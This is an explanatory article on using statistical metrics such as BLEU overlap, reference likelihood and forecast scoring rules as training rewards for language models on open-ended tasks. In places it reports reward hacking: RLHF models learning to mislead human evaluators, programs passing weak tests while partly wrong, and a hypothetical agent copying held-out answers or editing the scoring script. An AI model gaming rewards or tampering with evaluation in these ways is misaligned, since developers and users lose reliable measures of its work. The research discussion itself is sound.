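# Statistical metrics as training rewards for language models on open-ended tasks

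## What a statistical reward is and what it would replace

A language model first learns to predict text, and a later stage of training rewards it for outputs that score well on some measure. For the first chat assistants, that measure came from workers who compared pairs of answers, and training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. A statistical reward comes from a fixed formula applied to data, with no person or trained judge model scoring the output. It may be the overlap between a new summary and an existing one, or the error of a forecast once the event has happened.

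Whether such numbers can replace human judgement is hardest to determine for open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, proposing a hypothesis or planning research. These tasks have many acceptable outputs and no answer key that identifies the best one.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by randomly drawing one token after another, so the same prompt can yield many different outputs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, call this kind of rule for producing outputs a policy. The training software samples several outputs for a prompt, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers inside the network) to shift probability toward the outputs with higher rewards.

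"Better" needs a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets it from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with the others sampled for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the output's advantage:

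advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of an article. The policy writes four summaries, and the reward for each is its overlap with a summary that an editor wrote.

| Summary | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | −0.15 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
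| D | 0.60 | +0.25 | +1.67 |

The mean is 0.35. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, gives a formula for the standard deviation that divides by the group size. Under that formula, the four squared differences from the mean average 0.0225, and the square root of that is 0.15. The update then makes D more probable and the other three less probable. Every token in a summary gets the same advantage, so a good sentence in A becomes less probable along with the rest of A. GRPO also caps how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question rather than four.

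The advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group. If all the outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing old samples in GRPO, links this to tasks that are too easy or too hard. The overall size of the differences has no effect. Rewards of 0.3485, 0.3495, 0.3495 and 0.3525 give exactly the advantages in the table. If gaps that small are noise in the metric, the noise affects the update for that prompt as strongly as real differences would.

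### Where human labels come in

People supply labels by writing demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate, and by stating preferences between outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, known as RLHF, in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the policy against that reward model. The reward model is a network trained until it tends to give the higher score to the answer that people preferred. It can then score any number of new outputs without further human labels.

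The labels are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. He puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000, and some of the early batches are likely to be thrown away. Expert time costs more. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor, a firm that recruits specialists to grade AI work, claimed on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. By October, recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

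A developer who only wants to save money can use an AI judge, since Lambert estimates that a preference label from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. A statistical reward would have to offer something that neither kind of label provides, and the obvious candidate is evidence unaffected by any evaluator's taste or carelessness.

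That matters most where people cannot judge the output well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 people to check answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computing students to check programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They approved more of the outputs after RLHF in every setup, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Their rate of accepting wrong outputs rose by about 24 points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The models were small (7 billion parameters) and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures probably don't transfer to other settings, but one would expect changes in the same direction whenever approval is easier to get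 than correctness.

An automated reward can have the same blind spot as a human evaluator, as the programming half of the experiment shows. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so during training they used an automatic rule that gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest of its problem's tests, out of 34 on average. They chose the rule because evaluators in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests of their own. The policy learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the tests evaluators devised.

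### What a program can check

Automatic rewards had their first major successes in mathematics and code because a program can check most answers with little computation. It can compare a final answer with the known one, or compile generated code and run it against tests. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) describes this as a gap between generating and verifying, since a correct program may be hard to write but easy to test. Formal proofs can be checked more thoroughly because software can verify every step. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) points out that the software cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

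There is no comparable procedure for judging an essay. Two good essays on the same question may have different theses and no sentences in common, and their quality depends on who is reading and why. A hypothesis can be tested, but the experiment may take months, and a positive result does not show that the hypothesis was worth testing. Judging a research idea takes even longer, because somebody has to carry it out first.

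A single task often has some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. A program could count the artifacts, but it couldn't check in the same way whether the answer conveys a sense of mystery. A developer who rewards only the count will get five artifacts, but the reward won't depend on the quality of the rest of the answer.

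### Four families of statistical reward

Statistical rewards get around the missing answer key by scoring something connected with the output that a formula can handle. The main candidates fall into four families:

- Closeness to a reference text. The summaries above are an example. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference, and Yang and colleagues list a method called BLEUBERI that trains on it. Related rewards use the probability of the reference under a model.
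- Forecast scores. A policy gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by March. If the bank cuts, the squared error is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04; if it does not, the error is 0.64. The reward is the error with its sign reversed.
- Held-out performance. An agent (a language model that can run code and use tools) receives hospital records and builds a model to predict which patients will return within a month. The model gets 410 of 500 unseen cases right, and the agent's reward is 0.82.
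- Significance tests. An agent with survey data proposes that people with longer commutes sleep less, and its test gives a p-value of 0.03. If commuting and sleep were unrelated, data at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time. The reward might be 1 for any p-value below 0.05.

None of these formulas measures the quality of the essay, the reasoning or the idea. They also still depend on a good deal of human work, such as an editor writing the reference summary or hospital staff recording which patients came back. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that automatic scoring does not end human supervision when every new task needs a new target.

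Statistical rewards are easy to confuse with several other rewards that run without a person in the loop. A reward model is a fixed formula once trained, but the formula encodes human preferences. An AI judge applies standards it has learned. A rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt, makes the standards explicit, but an AI judge usually still decides whether the output meets them. AI judges can also be misled. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which a policy trained against a judge with no reference answer could learn to make wrong answers more convincing, and the errors could fool judges from other model families.

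Rewards based on the model's own confidence fall narrowly outside the definition of a statistical reward used here, which requires data from outside the policy. Chen and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that agreed with the majority. When the model was trained this way on questions it had also written, its accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%. A vote count is a formula, but all its data come from the policy, so an error that most samples share receives full reward and nothing outside the model can contradict it. Yang and colleagues report that longer training on majority votes can end in template answers or collapse.

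### Reporting, searching and training

People use a metric to report a result, guide a search, or train weights, and each use puts different optimization pressure on the metric. Practitioners therefore split their data into three sets. A model learns from the training set. The validation set is held out from training but scored during development, so that a person or an agent can choose between versions. The test set is kept out of every decision until the final measurement. When a validation score serves as the reward for a policy, the validation set becomes training data for that policy, even if the model the agent built was never trained on those records.

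Search does not change the agent's weights. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a system that keeps a tree of hypotheses about how to improve a piece of code or data, tests them, and uses a development score (a validation score, in the terms above) to decide what to try next. A candidate becomes the current best only if it also improves a held-out score. Arbor got the best held-out result on all six of its research tasks, with more than 2.5 times the average relative gain of the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Because the held-out set decides which candidates become the current best, it is no longer strictly an untouched test set. The gains also come from search, so they don't show what a policy would learn if thousands of weight updates optimized it for the development score.

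A metric that works well for search may still be a poor training reward. The simplest search method, best-of-N sampling, draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can do worse than a less accurate one when used to train a policy. This is because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while a training update also depends on how far apart they are. Training also moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N does, as Lambert notes, which gives it more opportunity to find outputs that the metric scores wrongly.

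Reported accuracy is also a weak guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compared their scores with the results of PPO training. Models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and top scorers often failed to help when they were built on a different base model from the policy.

A successful training run also doesn't prove that the metric measured the right thing. In Chen and colleagues' algebra experiment, accuracy rose from 44% to 60% with the majority-vote reward, but a comparison run that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 55%. A reward with no information about whether the algebra was right could therefore produce most of the gain. Any claim for a statistical reward needs a control like this.

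### How a proxy fails

Every reward discussed so far is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the developer wants but cannot measure directly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, overlap with an editor's summary may track quality well among summaries written by people who don't know about the metric. A policy trained on overlap produces different summaries, and the correlation may not hold for them.

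The proxy can fail through overfitting, which means raising the score by fitting chance features of the data used to compute it. An agent that tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck. Reward models trained on human labels can be overfitted too. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a set of preferences in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model, and after about 150,000 samples, gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other's.

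Reward hacking is raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Wen and colleagues cite an early case in which a model trained with ROUGE, another overlap metric, as its reward wrote summaries that scored high but were barely readable. Evaluation gaming is reward hacking that targets the scoring procedure. For example, the hospital agent could find the file with the 500 outcomes and copy them into its predictions, or edit the script that computes the accuracy.

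The remedies differ because the failures are detected in different ways. Fresh data expose overfitting because the score drops, and the validation-test gap (the validation score minus the score on untouched data) measures the drop. Unreadable summaries that score well on some articles will probably score well on others, so fresh data alone will not reveal the hack, and someone has to read the summaries or apply a different measure. An altered scoring script will report a high score on any data, so someone has to inspect the script itself.

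## Rewards for closeness to a reference text

A developer who has one good answer to a prompt can use it as a reference and reward the policy for getting close to it. Researchers have measured closeness in two main ways. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU compare the wording of the policy's output with that of the reference. Likelihood rewards, which apply to policies that reason before they answer, measure how probable the reference is given the reasoning. Both usually use a single reference as the standard, even when other answers would be acceptable.

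### How BLEU counts overlap

The word sequences that BLEU counts are n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, for n from 1 to 4. The precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and a repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference repeats it. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄))

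BP = 1 if the output is longer than the reference, otherwise exp(1 − reference length / output length)

Without the brevity penalty, a policy could output only four consecutive words from the reference and get the maximum score. Suppose the output has 80 tokens and the reference has 100. The penalty is exp(1 − 100/80), or 0.78. If 48 of the 80 tokens match, along with 24 of the 79 pairs, 12 of the 78 triples and 6 of the 77 runs of four, the geometric mean of the precisions is 0.22 and BLEU is 0.17. Padding the output with 20 tokens that match nothing would remove the penalty but lower every precision, and the score would still be 0.17. When there are several references, BLEU counts matches for each n-gram up to its highest count in any single reference.

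In 2016, Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU as a reward to train recurrent networks, the predecessors of today's language models. Later attempts in translation suffered from noisy gradient estimates and sometimes made the output worse. Other researchers found that BLEU correlated poorly with human judgement in translation, summarization and question answering, so few people expected it to work as a reward for a general chat model.

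### BLEU against a reward model

Before training any models for *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked how often BLEU agrees with people. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for one, and had other language models write references. BLEU then picked the answer that overlapped more with the references. With five references, it picked the users' favourite 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. BLEU came within four points of two reward models. The one with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and for the one with 27 billion, the paper gives 77.6% in the body and 75.6% in the introduction.

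Agreement depends on which model writes the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave 60.9%, which is worse than the length rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers and gave only 69.5%. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where two equivalent expressions may share few symbols.

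One prompt shows why counting shared phrases works. A user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The reference had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion. The answer people preferred had all of these, so it shared more n-grams with the reference than the answer with a wrong figure.

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public dataset that includes reference answers. People wrote 45% of the references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU, then ran GRPO with BLEU as the reward. For comparison, they also trained on the same prompts with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random rewards, or with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference token by token. The table gives average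 scores on four benchmarks of chat and instruction following, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
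| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The control with random rewards matters because such rewards had improved some Qwen models at mathematics. Here they raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by four, so the gains from BLEU came from the references. Training with BLEU gave a score 1.3 points lower than training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, 2.4 points lower on the smaller one, and slightly higher on Llama.

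The BLEU reward compares less favorably with supervised fine-tuning than with the reward model. One pass through 5,000 examples gives supervised fine-tuning far fewer updates than GRPO. When both ran for the same number of steps, fine-tuning beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and nearly tied with it on Llama. A developer with these references could have fine-tuned the model on them and done at least as well on the benchmarks.

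The choice of prompts made a large difference. In a smaller experiment on the 7B Qwen model, training on the 1,000 hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, and training on 1,000 random ones gave 40.7. Training on the easiest prompts gave 33.4, which is lower than with no training. Perhaps the sampled answers to an easy prompt all resemble the reference already, so the remaining BLEU differences come mostly from chance differences in wording, which GRPO would magnify.

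Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer to be at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second rater preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of pairs, and preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's if more than 5% of the pairs were ties. This is compatible with rough parity but doesn't establish it. The BLEU-trained model did better on an automatic check of factual claims against web search results, beating the reward-model version on two datasets and matching it on a third.

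Training with the BLEU reward can also amplify habits that are rare in the references, because one extra word hardly changes the BLEU score of a long answer. The trained 3B Qwen model opened 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although the word appears in fewer than 1% of the references.

### When overlap with the reference does harm

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, although Yapei Chang is an author of both papers. Citing earlier studies, they write that overlap metrics track human preferences poorly. They propose replacing these metrics with PrefBERT, a small model that takes an output and its reference and predicts a quality rating. PrefBERT was trained on about 19,000 rated answers, so it is a learned judge rather than a statistical reward.

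One study used GRPO to train two Qwen chat models with several rewards, including ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. The 3B model's rating fell from 3.59 before training to 3.37 with ROUGE-L and 3.49 with BERTScore, but rose to 3.98 with PrefBERT and 3.99 with a conventional reward model. The 1.5B model's rating fell much further, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore.

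Human ratings of the 3B models were more favorable to overlap metrics. Four of the paper's authors scored answers to a total of 150 prompts without seeing the model names. The average was 3.21 for the untrained model, 3.31 for ROUGE-L, 3.23 for BERTScore and 3.36 for PrefBERT. The policy trained with a conventional reward model averaged only 2.55 because it had learned to write answers averaging 710 words, up from 194 before training. GPT-4 had rated that policy highest of the trained ones, so part of the case against overlap metrics depends on a judge that seems to favor long answers. PrefBERT still led clearly in the share of answers rated 4 or 5, with 51% against about 42% for each overlap metric.

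Differences in the references probably explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. Li and colleagues took theirs from Reddit answers, an older OpenAI model and web documents. Fine-tuning the 3B model to reproduce these references lowered its GPT-4 rating from 3.59 to 2.59, whereas imitating the references usually helped in the BLEUBERI experiments. The starting models also differed. Chang and colleagues mostly used base models with a lot of room to improve at answering questions, while Li and colleagues used models that their developer had already tuned for chat. The choice of metric looks less important, since BLEU and BERTScore rewards gave the same benchmark average (44.2) when Chang and colleagues trained on five references per prompt.

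In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, a separate group (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with references from GPT-4o mini. The model's average score on five open-ended benchmarks rose from 11.6 to 31.6 with BLEU as the reward, compared with 12.6 for a random reward. A reward model reached 37.3 and supervised fine-tuning 36.3, so BLEU achieved most of the gain of either method. Some of the shortfall may come from using random prompts, since BLEU had worked best on hard ones.

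### Scoring only the parts that matter

BLEU gives a stock phrase as much credit as the key fact in the answer. Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this with a method called RLVRR. Before training, GPT-4o mini lists the key points that an answer must cover and picks keywords for each point from the reference. Together the keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a formula compares the sequence of keywords in the output with the sequence in the reference:

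score for a key point = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword sequence

A common subsequence is a series of keywords that occur in the same order in both texts, possibly with others between them. Suppose the reference explains a fish's extinction with the keywords "overfishing", "dams", "pollution" and "2003". An output that contains all four once, in that order, scores 1. Swapping the middle two reduces the score to 0.75, and repeating the whole list reduces it to 0.5.

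Without these details, when the reward was only the share of keywords present, the policy padded its answers to include more keywords, and the 3B model's benchmark average was 17.8 instead of 31.1. RLVRR averages the keyword score with a style score from short programs, also written by GPT-4o mini, that check properties such as length and formatting. With the full method, the 7B model scored 39.8, higher than with the reward model or with supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data (38.5).

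The reward is fixed during training, but a language model selects the keywords it counts beforehand. When the keywords were instead chosen with TF-IDF, a formula that favours words frequent in one text and rare elsewhere, the 3B model's average dropped to 27.4. That is about the same as with randomly chosen keywords (27.0) and below the 28.8 achieved with a reward model. So on the 3B model, RLVRR's advantage over a reward model depended on using a language model to select the keywords.

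### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference likely

A language model can compute the probability of any given text without generating it. Likelihood rewards use this to score reasoning. The policy reads the prompt and writes its reasoning, and the training software then places the reference after the reasoning and reads off the probability of each reference token. Call these probabilities q₁ to q_T for a reference of T tokens, each one given the prompt, the reasoning and the earlier reference tokens. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a study from Meta, compared several rewards that researchers have built from them:

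- Probability: q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T
- Average probability: (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T) / T
- Log-probability: ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_T
- Average log-probability: the same sum divided by T

The probability reward equals the chance that the policy would write the reference word for word. That makes sense for a reference like "42", but nobody expects a policy to reproduce an essay exactly. Better reasoning might, for example, raise the probability of every token in a 200-token reference from 0.5 to 0.55.

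| Reward | Every token at 0.5 | Every token at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵² |
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability | −138.6 | −119.6 |
| Average log-probability | −0.69 | −0.60 |

The better reasoning raises the log-probability by 19 nats (units of natural logarithm), but the probability reward is so small in both cases that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, would not help once both rewards are zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a related algorithm that subtracts the other samples' average reward but does not divide by the spread, so tiny rewards lead to tiny updates.

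Average probability and average log-probability also favour different tokens. Raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to the average probability as raising another's from 0.90 to 0.91. In log-probability, the unlikely token gains 0.69 nats and the likely one only 0.01. A log-probability reward therefore favours reasoning that makes the unlikely tokens in the reference more probable.

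Several published methods are variations on these formulas. RLPR uses the average probability. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it gave the 7B Qwen model a benchmark average of 36.7, between the averages for supervised fine-tuning and the reward model. NOVER uses a geometric mean of per-token perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability. It is 2 when every token has a probability of 0.5, and lower values mean better prediction. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probability depends most on the reasoning, because many tokens in a long answer are easy to predict from the words just before them.

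### What happens on long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two chat models of 3 billion parameters on mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with mostly long answers. They then measured the perplexity of references that the models had not trained on.

| Reward | Llama, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, proofs | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 | 3.85 | 3.27 | 4.04 |
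| Probability | 3.62 | 4.84 | 3.27 | 3.66 |
| Average probability | 3.05 | 2.59 | 2.78 | 2.46 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.77 | 2.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.77 | 2.44 |

As the 200-token example would suggest, the models did not improve on proofs when trained with the probability reward, and Llama got worse on Alpaca. Average probability did almost as well as log-probability, which matched supervised fine-tuning to two decimal places in every column.

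The match is so close because the reasoning had almost disappeared. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9 and Qwen's from 226 to 5, counting the tokens that mark where reasoning begins and ends. The policy that writes the reasoning also supplies the probabilities, so the training update has two parts. One reinforces reasoning that made the reference more likely. The other directly raises the probability of the reference given the preceding reasoning, as supervised fine-tuning does. Once the reasoning is gone, only the second part has any effect.

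Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference, which would push the policy towards shorter reasoning from the start. They tried to prevent the reasoning from collapsing by penalising short reasoning or by holding the policy closer to its starting point. Both measures preserved the reasoning but gave worse results. Starting from a model already trained to reason before answering stabilised the length, but it only equalled supervised fine-tuning. There is some evidence that longer training helps. JEPO, which averages the reference's probability over several samples of reasoning before taking the logarithm, was trained about ten times as long and eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers.

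On mathematics problems with short answers, the reasoning shrank at first and then recovered. When Llama chose the most likely token at each step, it solved 43.3% of the problems in MATH, a standard benchmark, after training on log-probability, and 42.7% after training on whether its answers were correct. With random sampling, it solved 34.7% after training on log-probability and 41.4% after training on correctness.

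The main results for long answers measure how well the models predict the reference texts. They don't include judgements of the proofs or answers the models would write, so they show only that the models match supervised fine-tuning at resembling the dataset.

### Predicting the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, did ask people to read the results. They collected 30 books published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. For a given chapter, the policy receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, then computes the perplexity of the author's real next chapter with and without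 the plan:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. Gurung and Lapata gave a reward of 0 for improvements below 0.05%, 0.5 for those from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for those from 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. The thresholds are low because even a good plan does little to predict the exact words of a chapter. Before training, the model's plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict on average.

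To test the plans, the frozen model wrote chapters from them, and people who worked in creative writing compared the chapters in pairs. According to a statistical model fitted to their choices, chapters from the trained planner had a 76.5% chance of beating chapters written without a plan and a 64.7% chance of beating chapters from an untrained planner. The advantage over chapters without a plan was largest in creativity (81.2%). Plot was nearly even at 52.9%, and chapters without a plan did slightly better on characters. With about 20 comparisons per pairing, all these figures have wide margins of error. Fine-tuning the model directly on the chapters, with only 1,004 available for training, made it so repetitive that it lost to the untrained model.

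Here the planner did better than supervised fine-tuning, while in the Meta experiments the reasoning gradually disappeared. One likely reason is the small dataset, which gave fine-tuning little to learn from. Another is probably that the scorer's weights are frozen, so the policy can't raise the reward by memorising the chapters and has to write something that helps the scorer predict them.

The improvement score is still a weak measure of quality. Its correlation with readers' preferences was 0.33 across 60 human comparisons. Readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to any model's version, so Gurung and Lapata dropped those comparisons from the main study.

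Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, later found that policies trained on this reward drifted into generic writing advice, such as saying that the chapter is interesting. This advice may make almost any published chapter a little more probable by steering the frozen model towards the style of a novel. The paper therefore subtracts from the reward a multiple of the improvement that the same plan produces on a random chapter from another book, so that a plan earns a high reward only if it helps with its own chapter more than with the unrelated one. With this change, the plans became more specific to their chapters, and their ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.046 to 0.136.

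### What the reference supplies

All of these rewards require a good reference answer. Novelists wrote the references for the story planner, while a mixture of paid writers, internet users and other language models wrote those for the chat models. References from a language model are cheap. For example, Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude to answer all 50,000 of their prompts. But developers trained the models that write these references partly on human preferences, so a policy that learns to match the references also learns those preferences indirectly. A developer whose own model is already the best available cannot get references this way, because no stronger model exists to write them.

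References written by a strong model do not always make a good reward. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model on references from five different language models. Its benchmark average after training ranged from 42.9 with o4-mini's references to 34.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which was about the same as before training. Gemini's answers were probably too long as targets for a policy limited to 512 tokens. The dataset's original references, about half of them written by people, gave the highest average, 45.3.

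Relying on one reference can penalize a good answer that is worded differently. Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan because it cost too much." The output "Councillors voted down the scheme over its price" has the same meaning but shares only the word "the", so its BLEU is zero. "The council approved the plan because it cost too little" reverses the meaning but scores 0.58. If both are in the same group of samples, GRPO makes the false sentence more probable and the true one less probable.

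Likelihood rewards are more tolerant of different wording because they don't compare the policy's answer with the reference, but they penalise different ideas. If a story-planning model produces a better twist than the novelist's, its plan makes the real chapter harder to predict and gets no reward.

Adding references widens the range of answers that can score well, but the benefit in training has been small. Using three references instead of one raised RLVRR's average from 30.7 to 31.1. With BLEU, five references gave 44.2, slightly less than the dataset's original references gave alone. Training towards references has not clearly narrowed the range of models' outputs either. On WildBench's creative tasks, the 7B model trained with BLEU scored 66.7 and the one trained with a reward model scored 67.2. Jiang and colleagues found that repeated samples from an RLVRR policy were about as varied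 as those from a policy trained on a reward model. But these models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned mostly from stronger writers, so moving towards the reference was usually an improvement. A policy that already writes better than its references would more often lose reward for its best answers.

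## Rewards for forecasts scored against what happened

The outcome of an event is the label for a forecast, so scoring the forecast requires no reference text. That label doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting skill, so a policy trained on outcomes can keep learning after it has surpassed every human forecaster.

### Why the future can serve as held-out data

In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the policy is given only news published up to a cutoff date. A separate resolver is also given later news and labels each question by whether the event happened. Software generated the questions from a news archive, and a frozen language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the resolver, so no human annotator took part.

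This still counts as a statistical reward, since a formula scores the forecast and the resolver never sees it. The resolver's mistakes add noise to the labels, but the policy can't raise its reward by persuading the resolver.

Researchers can train on questions that have already resolved, rather than wait for new events, by showing the policy only articles from before the forecast date. The outcomes then work like held-out data, provided the policy has no access to them from other sources.

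### Why the best strategy is to report the true chance

Let p be the forecast probability and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two rewards are common:

- Brier reward: −(p − y)²
- Log reward: ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the highest expected reward by reporting its true belief. The table compares their expected rewards with those from a reward linear in the error, −|p − y|, when the true chance is 0.7.

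| Forecast | Brier | Log | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.30 |

When an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected Brier and log rewards are highest for a forecast of 0.7, but the expected linear reward is highest for a forecast of 1.0. Under the linear reward, raising the forecast by 0.1 gains 0.1 in the 70% of cases where the event happens and loses 0.1 in the other 30%, so a higher forecast always has a higher expected reward. For a forecast p and a true chance q, the expected Brier reward is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true chance.

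The log reward has no lower limit, so developers usually cap the penalty. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cap makes the rule slightly improper. Suppose the formula treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and the true chance is 0.0005. A forecast of 0 receives the same penalty as a forecast of 0.0005 if the event happens, and scores slightly better if it doesn't.

Researchers usually report the Brier reward with its sign reversed, as a Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a policy that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Researchers also report calibration error, which is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and the frequencies at which the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

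### What training on outcomes has achieved

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 generated questions. The prompts included news headlines from before the forecast date. *Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B, and one of its tests used 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on GPT-OSS-120B.

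Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet, a system that searches a news archive itself and forecasts the same event on several dates. Many of its questions have more than two options, so its Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all the options and can reach 2.

The table gives Brier scores on test questions. Each row uses a different set of questions, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

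| Policy | Training questions | Reward | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
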